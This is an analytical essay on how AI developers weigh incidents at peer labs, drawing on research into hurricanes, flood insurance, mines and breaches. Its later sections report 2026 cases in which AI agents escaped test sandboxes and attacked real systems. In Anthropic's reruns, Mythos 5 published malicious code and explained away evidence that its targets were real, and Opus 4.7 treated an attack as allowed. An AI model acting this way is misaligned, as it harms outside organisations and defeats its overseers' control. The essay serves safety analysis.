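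### Firms that a hurricane just missed

Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied American companies just outside the area that a hurricane had damaged. Hurricanes are a good test of overreaction because a strike in the past two years did not raise an area's chance of another, and hurricanes have reached the US mainland at about the same average rate since 1850. A manager whose company escaped damage therefore had no new reason to think the danger had grown.

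The study covers 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that each did more than $5 billion of damage, and uses the quarterly accounts of 11,948 firms. Dessaint and Matray could not observe what managers believed, so they looked at how much cash the firms held, because companies keep cash partly to survive sudden losses. They compared firms headquartered in the counties closest to the disaster zone with firms elsewhere in the country.

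After a hurricane, the nearby firms increased their cash by 1.1 percentage points of total assets compared with the distant ones, or about $15 million on average. They had held about 18% of their assets in cash beforehand, so the change was modest. Cash rose for four quarters and returned to its old level over the next year. The nearby firms also mentioned hurricanes in their regulatory filings more often. At the peak, they were 62% more likely than normal to do so, but this effect had also disappeared two years after the hurricane.

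Cash was back to normal after only 21 months, and the speed of this reversal is Dessaint and Matray's main argument against reasonable learning. A manager who had never thought about hurricanes and now realised that they were a danger should have kept the extra cash. A manager who had merely underestimated the danger might gradually relax as quiet years went by, but because disasters are rare, one quiet year should provide little reassurance.

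Several results count against the possibility that the hurricane affected nearby firms through the local economy. Their sales and income did not improve, and their investment did not drop, as it might have if they had been waiting out a period of uncertainty. Cash also rose only the first and second times a firm was near a disaster, whereas economic effects should recur every time. Dessaint and Matray found that firms also saved more where local effects were implausible. These included companies exposed to hurricanes but far from the storm, and American companies in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad. The earthquake case is the closest to an incident at another AI developer, since managers were reacting to a distant disaster that had happened to someone else.

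Showing that the managers overreacted is harder. They changed their behaviour while the risk stayed the same, so they must have been wrong at some point, but they may have been too complacent before the hurricane, sensible for a year, and complacent again afterwards. The better evidence of overreaction is that investors put a lower value on the nearby firms' cash after the hurricane, which suggests that investors thought the extra cash wasteful. Dessaint and Matray also point out that the extra $15 million roughly equals the $14 million in market value that a firm loses on average when a hurricane hits it, although the chance of a major hurricane hitting these firms was only 6%. This is weaker evidence, because a reserve has to cover the loss if it happens, and 6% of $14 million, or $840,000, would cover little of it.

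Investment professionals seem to react to disasters too. *Saliency Bias In Mutual Fund Portfolios And Its Implications* reports that fund managers near a disaster zone avoided firms there more than distant managers did, and that better local information did not explain the difference. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, examined 357,649 votes by investment funds on environmental proposals. Funds were more likely to support these proposals right after a hurricane hit the area around their headquarters, even at companies the hurricane had not affected. However, these fund managers were close to the disasters, unlike a developer that reads about an incident at a peer.

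### Flood insurance and local television

The second field study examines a situation more like learning about a danger from the news. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) studied when American homeowners buy flood insurance. The federal government sets the price, which depends on the flood zone and hardly changes after a flood. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy, and detailed maps of the risk are public. A sudden increase in sales after a flood therefore suggests that people have changed their minds about the danger.

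In communities that had a large flood between 1990 and 2007, the number of flood insurance policies per person was 8% higher in the year of the flood than in the year before it, and 9% higher a year later. The number then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) found a similar temporary rise in Georgia between 1978 and 2010, but it used data from the same federal programme, so it is not a fully independent check.

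Gallagher also examined communities that had escaped the flood but received the same local television news as those that hadn't. Stations in these areas broadcast about three times as many stories about flooding when there was a major flood. Insurance take-up in the unflooded communities rose by about a third as much as in the flooded ones, and the effect lasted six years. Within a television area, distance from the flood made no difference. Accounting for television removed most of the apparent effect of living close to a flood.

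People also reacted just as strongly whether or not the flooded community had a flood history like their own. If two places have flooded about equally often for decades, residents of one should learn more from a flood in the other than from a flood somewhere very different. Media coverage seems to have influenced people more than the flood's relevance to them did.

To separate bias from learning, Gallagher simulated homeowners who use the full record of major floods since 1958 and update their estimates in the standard statistical way. Their estimates did not follow the rise and fall in real insurance sales, because one more flood adds little to a long record. For example, five floods in 50 years suggest a risk of 10% a year, and another flood the next year raises that to 11.8%. Someone who remembers only the last ten years, with one flood, would also start at 10% but would jump to 18%. Real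 homeowners behaved more like the person with the shorter memory. In the published version, Gallagher concludes that the best explanation is learning by people who forget past floods or never knew about them, though he considers availability also compatible with the data.

The reaction may not be a bias, because homeowners move. A family that arrived five years ago may know only about the floods since then and reason sensibly from those. Gallagher found that a model built on this assumption, using real migration rates, could reproduce the pattern, and that insurance take-up fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers. But counties with high migration did not have a larger jump in take-up after a flood. Ignorance of local history could also explain why similar flood histories made no difference, since people can't compare histories they don't know.

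According to Gallagher, most researchers think too few homeowners have flood cover, so the jump in sales after a flood may be a temporary move towards a sensible level rather than a sign that people bought too much. But most buyers pay 30% to 40% more than their expected damage, which makes it harder to say what the sensible level is.

Like the family that has just moved in, frontier developers have no long experience with AI agents to forget, so a large change after one incident is weaker evidence of bias than it would be in a town with decades of flood records. In an article about his study, Gallagher contrasts floods with a cluster of cancer cases that all occurred within three years. A standard learning model could explain how people's beliefs changed after the cancer cases, and he suggests that homeowners find it harder to use information from many years ago. Most of the known break-ins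 by AI agents happened within a single year, so developers have had little time to forget them. Research on organisational learning addresses more directly how concern fades over the years.

Hurricanes also differ from AI incidents in that one hurricane carries no information about the next, so Dessaint and Matray could treat any lasting change in a manager's view of the danger as unjustified. An incident at one AI developer often does carry information about others, so some reaction is justified, and it is hard to separate that part from the rest.

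### What counts as near

A company can be near a hurricane only in physical distance, but AI developers can be near each other in several ways. Such nearness is evidence about a developer's own risk if it makes the developer more likely to share the cause of another's incident, but otherwise it only draws attention to the incident.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its test machines have an internet connection they shouldn't have, and then hears that another developer's machines had one. If the two share a supplier, this news might be four times as likely if the first developer's machines have the fault as if they don't, and its estimate should rise to 31%. If the two companies only have offices on the same street, the news is equally likely either way, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

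An incident at another developer is most clearly relevant to a developer's own risk when the two share a supplier, as the faults in Irregular's tests showed. But sharing a supplier makes the incident evidence only about what that supplier provides. The two developers may also buy different services from it, in which case they have less in common than sharing a supplier suggests.

Similarity between two developers' models matters most when the incident is an unauthorised action by a model. If both developers train their models to persist with difficult tasks and reward them in similar ways, reckless behaviour by one model is a reason to test the other. Similar scores on public tests are a poorer guide, since two models can be equally good at hacking but differ in whether they stop when they realise a target is real. Unfortunately, developers know much more about their competitors' scores than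 about how those competitors train their models.

Staff connections between developers are harder to classify. An engineer who designed test environments at one developer and now designs them at another may have brought the same mistake along, so an incident at the first is evidence about risk at the second. More often, people have friends or former colleagues at the company where the incident happened, and hear about it early and in detail from someone who is upset. The details may be useful, but the friendship doesn't make their own systems any less secure.

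A nearby incident attracts more attention, but for most failures of AI models, distance should not affect how a developer judges its own risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both have headquarters in San Francisco, so staff at one will talk about an incident at the other. Sharing a city does not make either company's models more likely to escape a sandbox. Distance does matter for some risks, such as an earthquake or a burglar targeting local offices.

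A recent incident may well be more relevant than an old one, because it involved models more like those in use now. But outsiders notice an incident when a company discloses it, so an old incident can seem recent. Anthropic disclosed its January 2026 break-in in September, after the three later ones had been disclosed. A developer judging an incident's relevance should consider when it happened and which model was involved, not when it was reported.

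These attention effects can also lead developers to give too little weight to relevant incidents. For example, an incident at a developer in Beijing may involve a training method very similar to one used in San Francisco, but staff in San Francisco may never discuss it if the only account is in Chinese and none of them knows anyone who works at the Beijing developer.

### What to expect from developers, and how to test it

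If availability and salience distort developers' estimates of their own risk, those estimates should rise after a heavily reported incident and gradually fall as people stop talking about it, even if nobody has fixed anything. The fall alone would not prove bias, because a company might have replaced the model in question or improved its monitoring. A researcher would need to know what else had changed.

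A better test would compare how developers respond to a famous incident and to a less famous but more relevant one. For a customer of Irregular that wanted to know whether its own test machines were online, Meta's brief disclosure in August 2026 was more informative than the much more famous Hugging Face breach, which had begun in tests that OpenAI ran itself. If the customer's estimate of the likelihood of that fault rose more after the breach than after Meta's disclosure, it would be giving the breach too much weight, unless it had already learned of the fault privately.

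If vivid incidents count for too much, developers should also neglect risks that lack them. The break-ins of 2026 did not involve stolen model weights, so there was no comparable story about theft. If developers lowered their estimates of theft that summer without any new evidence about it, or moved security staff away from preventing it without comparing the risks, that would suggest that the break-ins had drawn attention away from theft. Weaker reactions to the third and fourth incidents of a kind would prove little, because developers who used statistics correctly would also react less to them.

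Researchers could start by counting how often public system cards and risk reports discuss escapes from test environments before and after July 2026, much as Dessaint and Matray counted mentions of hurricanes in company filings. They could then check whether the number falls again by 2028. But companies also write these documents for regulators and journalists, so a mention may reflect what outsiders want to read about.

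A developer could collect better data by having staff write down numerical estimates every month for a fixed list of possible incidents, including some that have never happened. Engineers could separately rate how relevant each new peer incident was, using descriptions that omit the company's name and the severity of the harm. If the estimates followed press coverage more closely than these ratings, attention would be a more likely cause of the changes than relevance. The timing of other news would help separate the two, because an incident that a company discloses on election day gets less coverage than it would in a quiet week but is just as relevant.

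The easiest test is an experiment with one developer's employees. Everyone would read the same account of an incident, but a randomly chosen half would be told that the company involved was across the street, and the rest that it was on another continent. If the first group gave higher estimates for a failure that has nothing to do with location, the difference would measure the effect of attention alone. The experiment would capture only individual first reactions. The reviewers who check a company's formal estimate might correct these, although the firms in the hurricane study also had committees and procedures.

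## How organisations learn from other organisations' failures

A company can react too strongly to an accident and too weakly a year or two later without any change in how it learns. This happens even with one of the simplest learning rules:

new estimate = old estimate + g × (what happened − old estimate)

Here "what happened" is 1 if an incident occurred that month and 0 otherwise. The number g, between 0 and 1, sets how much each month's outcome changes the estimate.

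Suppose a developer tracks one kind of incident across the industry and correctly estimates a 2% chance of one each month. If g is 0.1 and an incident occurs, the estimate rises by a tenth of the remaining 98 percentage points, to 11.8%. Each month without an incident then lowers the estimate by a tenth of its current value.

| Quiet months since the incident | Estimate if g = 0.1 | Estimate if g = 0.02 |
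|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| 12 | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| 17 | Just under 2% | 2.8% |
| 24 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 36 | 0.3% | 1.9% |

With g at 0.1, the developer overweights the incident for 16 months and then starts to underweight it. Because rare incidents are usually far apart, an estimate made this way would be too low in about seven months out of ten. It would still be right on average over many years, because the overestimates in the other months are much larger. A critic would probably find the developer alarmist a month after the incident and complacent two years later.

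If the true risk never changed, g should shrink as the record grew. A developer that had seen one incident in 50 months, and then another in the next month, should estimate the monthly risk at two in 51, or 3.9%, which implies a g of about 0.02. With g fixed at 0.1, an incident loses half its influence within seven months, which makes sense only if evidence goes out of date quickly.

### Underweighting rare events

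*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared reading the odds before choosing, as people do in most experiments on risk, with learning them by trial. The study gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options, using six problems in all. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons, each of which produced a random outcome when pressed, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing for real money.

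One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, and the gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The difference was always in the direction expected if the button-pressers gave the rare outcome too little weight, though in one problem it could easily have been due to chance.

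Hertwig and colleagues found two reasons. First, the students stopped early, after a median of 15 presses per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than the odds implied. In the 32-point problem, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only six of the other 13 did. Second, the students relied more on recent outcomes. The second half of their presses predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half only 59%. Rare outcomes are seldom among the latest few, so relying on recent ones has much the same effect as a large g.

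Researchers disagree about how much of the underweighting of rare events is a mistake in judgement. Fox and Hadar suggested that people may correctly weigh what they see but see too little. Barron and Ursino (2013) replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that this sampling error does not fully explain the effect. If Fox and Hadar are right, a developer could fix most of the problem by adding other companies' records to its own. If people also neglect rare events they have seen, the developer would need a procedure that regularly reminds staff of old cases.

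This seems to contradict the research on availability, but many of the students had no example of the rare outcome to recall. So a person can underweight a danger for years, then overweight it after reading about a vivid case.

It also matters how people learn about the danger. Hertwig and colleagues compared parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a certain vaccine with doctors who have vaccinated many children and hardly ever seen it happen. At an AI developer, engineers who have watched thousands of uneventful test runs are in the doctors' position, and executives who read a report on the Hugging Face breach are in the parents'. They may disagree about the danger even if both know the same statistics. (The experiment measured what people chose, so it is only indirect evidence about what they believed.)

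### Learning from very few cases

Organisations that face rare disasters can't learn from repeated trials. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two things they do instead. They learn more from each event by examining it in greater detail and from several points of view, and they also learn from near misses and imagined scenarios.

The Hugging Face breach offers plenty of material for the first approach, because another developer could go through OpenAI's chronology and ask at each step whether the same thing could happen in its own organisation. This could reveal ways of failing that the developer had never considered. However many lessons it draws, though, they all come from one breach, so it can learn very little from them about how often such failures happen. March and colleagues warned that these methods don't guarantee valid knowledge, or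 even agreement about what an event meant.

Another danger is that companies see too few failures because, as Jerker Denrell argued in 2003, they mostly learn from companies that survived. Suppose 100 cautious companies earn $10 million each, while 100 others take a gamble that earns half of them $20 million and the other half nothing. The companies that earn nothing close. Anyone who studies only the survivors will see that the gamblers earned twice as much, although the two groups earned the same on average. Denrell also told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people call the same decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't.

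AI developers don't usually disappear after a safety incident, so this problem is less serious for them, but uneventful cases can go missing too. To learn whether giving models internet access during tests is dangerous, a developer would need to hear from testers who did so without trouble, and those testers have little reason to publish. If the developer hears only about the tests that went wrong, it may blame a feature that was just as common in the tests that went well.

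### Railroads and coal mines

Researchers call it vicarious learning when an organisation changes its behaviour because of what happened to another. The best evidence comes from industries where accidents are frequent enough to analyse statistically.

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its "aspiration level", the rate it would regard as acceptable. The further a railroad's accident rate was from that level, the less it learned from its own experience and the more it learned from that of other railroads. They suggest that a company performing about as expected refines what it already does, while one with surprising results searches more widely.

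In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to the railroad industry, covering the same period they had studied nearly two decades earlier. They found that railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own. This learning depended on third parties that investigated accidents and recommended changes, or studied patterns across the whole system and introduced new rules. They conclude that organisations shouldn't be left to learn from failures by themselves.

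Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied 20,864 American coal mines between 1983 and 2006, which had 938 fatal accidents between them. According to BYU, where he worked, a fatal accident made another one at the same mine about 85% less likely over the next two years. A fatal accident at one mine made another at any American mine only about 2.5% to 3% less likely.

A mine's own accident therefore had roughly 30 times the effect of an accident elsewhere, but there were far more accidents elsewhere. If the small effects multiplied and never faded, it would take between 62 and 75 accidents at other mines to match one of its own, and the country had about 39 a year. The calculation is crude, but it shows that a mine could react weakly to each accident elsewhere and still learn a lot from all of them together, as the railroads apparently did.

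It's harder to say whether 2.5% to 3% is a sensible response. One more accident in a record of several hundred should hardly change anyone's estimate of how dangerous mining is. Madsen's data couldn't show why the mines became safer, but he thought an accident elsewhere reminded people to follow existing safety procedures. A mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years on average, so its staff can easily forget the danger. If he is right, a peer's accident can improve safety by temporarily reminding staff of what they already know, even if it provides little new information. A strong reaction therefore doesn't necessarily mean they overweighted the accident.

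### Rockets and data breaches

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) covers more than 4,600 space launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426, or about one in 11, failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that hadn't. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, the organisations retained 89% of what they learned from a failure after a year, but only 34% of what they learned from a success.

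In the simple learning rule, keeping 34% of knowledge after a year means a g of about 0.09 a month, close to the 0.1 in the example, and keeping 89% means about 0.01. The comparison is loose because Madsen and Desai inferred knowledge from later launches and did not ask anyone to estimate a risk. The percentages also concern an organisation's own launches, and a developer might remember another company's failure much less well than its own.

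Data breaches resemble AI incidents in that they involve software and often come from mistakes that other companies could also be making. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, studied companies whose peers had suffered a breach. These companies later had fewer "material weaknesses", which are serious flaws in the internal checks behind their accounts, including in their computer systems. They were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert among their top managers.

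Ashraf's result suggests that companies act on a peer's breach as well as talk about it. But better internal checks don't necessarily lead to fewer break-ins, and a company may hire an expert to reassure investors. The study also can't show whether the companies did too much or too little.

Auditors and suppliers can see inside several competing companies that can't see inside each other, so they can pass lessons from one to another. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, found that companies were significantly less likely to suffer a breach if their auditors had improved how they tested computer controls. Some auditors had improved after inspectors criticised their work, others after a breach at another client. Irregular, a supplier, did something similar in July 2026 when it told its other customers about the fault that Anthropic had found.

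### How long the lesson lasts

A fatal accident made a mine safer, but this effect began to fade after two years, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. Madsen had expected the effect to last longer. A minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one at the same mine by 7%, but only for a year.

Staff turnover is one possible reason. Madsen noted that 37% of mining employees left each year. If everyone was equally likely to leave, about 40% of those working at a mine during an accident would still be there after two years, but only about 10% after five. But the effect of accidents at other mines grew stronger after three or four years before tapering off. Madsen thought stricter regulation was the likely cause. New rules take time to introduce, but they still apply after the people who remember the accident have left.

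A company can also lose interest in safety while it still remembers the accident. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler studied 146 drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). In Avnet's *Never Again…*, Polidoro writes that a third of the companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Those companies then applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing, but their focus on safety weakened again over time.

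Polidoro gave several reasons why some organisations don't learn from catastrophic failure in Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*. Journalists and the public move on, a period without another failure makes the company feel safe, and new products or cost cuts start to seem more urgent. Only the second reason changes how the company judges its own risk. In the other two cases, managers might estimate the same risk as they did just after the accident and still spend less on preventing another.

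It isn't clear how far this cycle extends beyond drug companies. The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* describes it as common to organisations in all industries, a claim that goes well beyond the sample. The cycle also began with a company's own error. A developer that reads about a peer's error faces less public pressure and may return to its old priorities sooner.

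### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss can make an organisation less careful. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. Early the next year, foam broke off Columbia, which was lost with its crew of seven. Investigators then recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the difference to NASA counting the Atlantis flight as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

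Dillon and Tinsley reproduced this kind of reasoning in experiments published in 2008 as *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. People who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't, apparently because the near misses made the danger feel smaller.

March and colleagues noticed that a near miss can reasonably support two opposite conclusions. If two aircraft almost collide, the event shows both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. Which conclusion matters more depends on what people expected beforehand.

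Suppose a developer expects its models to escape from a test environment 0.1 times per 100,000 runs, and thinks half of all escapes would do serious harm. It therefore expects 0.05 harmful escapes per 100,000 runs. Its models then escape four times in the next 100,000 runs, each time harmlessly. Under the formulas from the insurance example, if the developer had little earlier evidence about either number, it should now expect about two escapes per 100,000 runs and think that one in six would be harmful. Its estimate of harmful escapes rises to 0.34 per 100,000 runs, almost seven times what it was, because the increase in expected escapes outweighs the fall in the share expected to be harmful.

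A second developer has a long record of about two escapes per 100,000 runs, but has never learned what they lead to. It also starts by assuming that half would be harmful, so it expects one harmful escape per 100,000 runs. If it sees the same four harmless escapes, its estimate should fall to 0.36. The near misses lower the second developer's estimate and raise the first's, so the two end up almost the same.

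NASA knew that foam could break off, so a flight that survived a foam strike gave some reassurance about how much damage foam did. But one flight was very weak evidence, and a piece that hit a different part of the shuttle could do far more harm. When OpenAI's managers let the tests resume in early July 2026, they may have thought they had contained the problem, when it was really a sign that agents could get out repeatedly. A developer that reads about a harmless escape at another developer could make the same mistake if it considers only the lack of damage.

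### How far AI development resembles these industries

The biggest difference between mines and frontier AI developers is the number of cases. Madsen could detect a change of 2.5% to 3% because he had more than 20,000 mines. An average mine has one fatal accident in 250 years of operation, and 15 frontier developers would need almost 17 years to accumulate that much operation between them. Even if AI developers learned from one another as well as mines do, nobody could confirm it from accident counts any time soon.

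Researchers can study how companies respond to failures at other companies even when those failures are rare, as long as there are enough companies. *From Shares to Shields* cites an estimate that a public company had a 0.047% chance of a data breach in a given year, or about one in 2,100. But there are thousands of public companies, so one of them has a breach fairly often.

Failures are also easier to recognise in the older industries. A fatal accident or an exploding rocket is obvious, and investigators can usually work out the physical cause. AI incidents can go unnoticed for months, so a developer that appears safer in the year after an incident at another developer may have learned from it or just missed its own incidents.

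Experienced accident investigators and regulators could turn one railroad's accident into rules for the rest. AI developers have outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but METR examines what companies agree to show it, and neither can order other developers to change their tests. The railroad result therefore suggests that stronger third parties would help, but it is weak evidence that AI developers will learn as much from one another as railroads did without them.

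AI technology also changes faster than mining. A mine operator that relaxes its precautions five years after a roof collapse has probably made a mistake, because the rock is no safer than before. A developer may be right to give less weight to a two-year-old report about a retired model, but several failures in the summer of 2026 had little to do with any particular model. Anthropic had told its models they were offline when they weren't, and OpenAI's managers didn't know what another team had seen. Replacing the model corrects neither problem, so developers have less reason to discount those lessons over time.

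## How developers decide whether a peer's incident could happen to them

What a developer learns from another company's incident depends on whether it decides early on that the same thing could happen in its own systems. The more alike the two companies are in relevant ways, the more the incident should count. A developer that wants to dismiss an incident can always find some difference between the companies, but that difference justifies dismissing it only if it is related to the cause.

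Developers seldom have all the facts about a peer's incident. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, said in The Synergist, a magazine for workplace health specialists, that looking for lessons in an accident at a similar facility is established good practice. He added that this can be hard, because outsiders can't investigate for themselves and have to rely on public information and professional contacts. Other AI developers were in that position for five weeks in the summer of 2026, between OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face breach and its technical report.

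### Distancing

Cook and Woods's 2006 book chapter *Distancing Through Differencing* describes one way this judgement goes wrong. Distancing means dismissing another organisation's accident by pointing to differences, real or imaginary, that do not bear on its cause.

One example is a chemical fire at a large plant that made high-technology products. The fire broke out while workers were maintaining a machine in the clean room, and automatic safety systems put it out by cutting off the flow of chemicals to the machine. People at the plant knew that a similar fire had already happened at one of the company's plants in another country, but they had decided that it had little to do with them because they thought the workers overseas were less skilled. After the second fire, workers in the same part of the plant explained it in much the same way, this time blaming the poorer skills of another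 shift.

The organisation was well run by almost any standard, and its staff may have been right about the workers overseas, but they had no good reason to think skill had made the difference. If the maintenance procedure itself could start a fire, skilled workers who followed it carefully would have the same accident. The staff could have asked whether the first fire would have been much less likely if they had done the work themselves. If so, skill was a relevant difference, and they could reasonably have worried less.

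Companies can also fail to learn from an accident without dismissing it. *Learning From Organizational Incidents* (Huber, van Wijgerden and colleagues, 2008) describes a safety audit at a European chemical company with more than a dozen plants on one site, which included interviews with 28 operators and 21 managers. Many employees said that after a big accident in another plant they only got an email. The company's internal website reported that an accident had happened, but not its cause or what managers had done to prevent another. The operators wanted to know more about failures in other plants, but without the cause they couldn't tell whether the same accident could happen in theirs. An outsider might mistake this for indifference. More information would help these operators, whereas people who are distancing themselves from an accident may use extra details to find more differences.

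### Seeing one's own risk as below average

A developer may also start out believing it is safer than its competitors. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, 258 American college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated their chances of good events as above average and of bad ones, such as divorce or a heart attack, as below average. Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism, because a whole group can't be better off than its own average.

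In a second study, Weinstein asked students to list what affected their own chances of experiencing eight of these events, then showed the lists to other students. The students who read the lists were less optimistic about their own chances, but still somewhat optimistic. He attributed this optimism to people thinking of the factors in their own favour and forgetting that others have just as many. A developer is in a similar position because it knows its own safeguards in detail but knows its competitors mainly through their incidents.

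Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that results like Weinstein's can be a statistical artefact. Suppose five in every 100 people will get a disease, and everyone knows in advance whether they will get it. The average risk is 5%, so 95 people are right to say that their risk is below average. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), those 95 answer −3 and the other five answer +3, so the average answer is −2.7. The group looks very optimistic, although nobody has made a mistake. Small samples add to the problem, because a sample of 20 people has a 36% chance of including nobody who will get the disease, and then everyone in it correctly gives a low answer.

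Harris and Hahn argued only that this method can't show whether people are realistic, not that they are. Their objection is weaker against Weinstein's second study, because the events were the same whether or not the students had read the lists.

Most AI developers could truthfully say that they are safer than average. If nine developers each have a 2% chance of a serious incident this year and a tenth has a 52% chance, the average is 7%, and nine of the ten are below it. Someone who wants to show that a developer is too optimistic therefore needs evidence about that developer, such as forecasts that its later record contradicts.

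The evidence that developers think this way is anecdotal. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people he talked to at Anthropic thought the company would muddle through because it was better at "operational excellence" than its competitors. This is one critic's summary of private conversations, and the people he talked to might be right about the competitors. The same post quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, as saying that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. If so, OpenAI may have few people who have seen distancing lead to an accident.

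### The differences Anthropic listed in July

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July 2026, it praised OpenAI for publishing its own account. It then wrote that the two companies' incidents were "quite different" apart from models reaching systems they shouldn't have, and listed four differences.

Anthropic found its incidents through its own review, before the affected organisations noticed anything. That is relevant to how Anthropic finds problems, but not to why the break-ins happened or how much harm they did. It also isn't entirely to the company's credit, because Anthropic acknowledged in its post about the incidents that watching the tests live would have helped it find the problem sooner.

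Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown software flaw, while Claude had used a connection that was already open. This difference matters for understanding the cause and deciding what to fix, but it doesn't clearly make Anthropic's case more reassuring. A much weaker model could have used an open connection, and since Claude never had to break out, the incidents couldn't show whether it would have tried.

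The most important claim was that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. According to Anthropic, Claude attacked real systems because it believed, arguably reasonably, that they were part of a simulation. If that fully explains the incidents, a developer could prevent a repeat by fixing its tests, without changing the model.

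Each break-in needed both an open connection and a model that would attack what it found at the other end. Anthropic could have prevented the incidents by removing either, so calling them operational names only one of the two causes. OpenAI could have called the Hugging Face breach operational too, since its models got out through faulty software and the company had not applied its monitoring to those tests.

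The last difference was that Anthropic's newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real, which limited the harm in one incident. If newer models reliably did this, future incidents would also be less likely. But this was a single run, and the model had broken into the company's application before it stopped.

Anthropic admitted that the line between an operational failure and an alignment failure was not sharp, and that it would need more tests to know whether newer models behaved better. It also wrote that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed about its surroundings.

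### What Anthropic withdrew in September

On 9 September, Anthropic took back its main explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It instead blamed biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

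The most detailed evidence concerns Mythos 5, which had published malicious code on a public software library. Anthropic's staff showed separate copies of the model what it had seen during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies rated 79% of the pieces as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% of them this way. It could therefore recognise the evidence but had mostly explained it away or ignored it.

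Staff then edited the record so that the internet looked more obviously real, and restarted the model from just before it committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test stayed at about 45%. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the target was fake, it should have attacked less often once it had doubts.

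When staff inserted a blunter warning that the machine was on the public internet, the model never published the code by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch also worked, but the effect faded. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

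Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. This fits the July explanation somewhat better, because clearer instructions might have prevented the attack.

The tests also weakened two of the other differences from July. When staff reran the research model that had stopped, it kept attacking in most cases, so it may have stopped in July only by luck. Anthropic also built tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox, and a scenario based partly on the Hugging Face breach. Across these and its other new tests, Mythos 5 was the model most prone to leaving its sandbox or attacking outsiders. After these results, Anthropic could take little reassurance from the fact that Claude had earlier used an opening that was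 already there.

In a test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All these figures are quite uncertain, because the edited records may not reproduce the real conditions and Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the answers. The company said it had more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

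In judging how serious its incidents were, Anthropic noted that each run involved a single copy of Claude, which neither coordinated with other agents nor tried to hide what it had done. Another developer might treat the incidents differently from the Hugging Face breach for these reasons. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in that breach, so coordination is relevant to both its cause and its harm. But because each copy of Claude worked alone, the incidents can't show what several copies would have done with a shared message board. The lack of concealment is more reassuring, because it makes misbehaviour easier to find in the records.

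### How Google and Meta described their cases

According to Eastern Eye, Google said that Gemini's three break-ins during Irregular's tests caused no harm and that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment. Google also said that Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real.

Other developers cannot infer an incident's cause from the fact that it did no harm. A model that guesses a password and finds nothing important has done the same thing as one that guesses a password and finds a customer database.

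The fact that Gemini stopped is more relevant, because it suggests that the model would limit the damage in future cases too, although it stopped only after it had got in. Three cases are also weak evidence, because a model that stopped only half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three. Anthropic's research model also looked well behaved until staff reran it.

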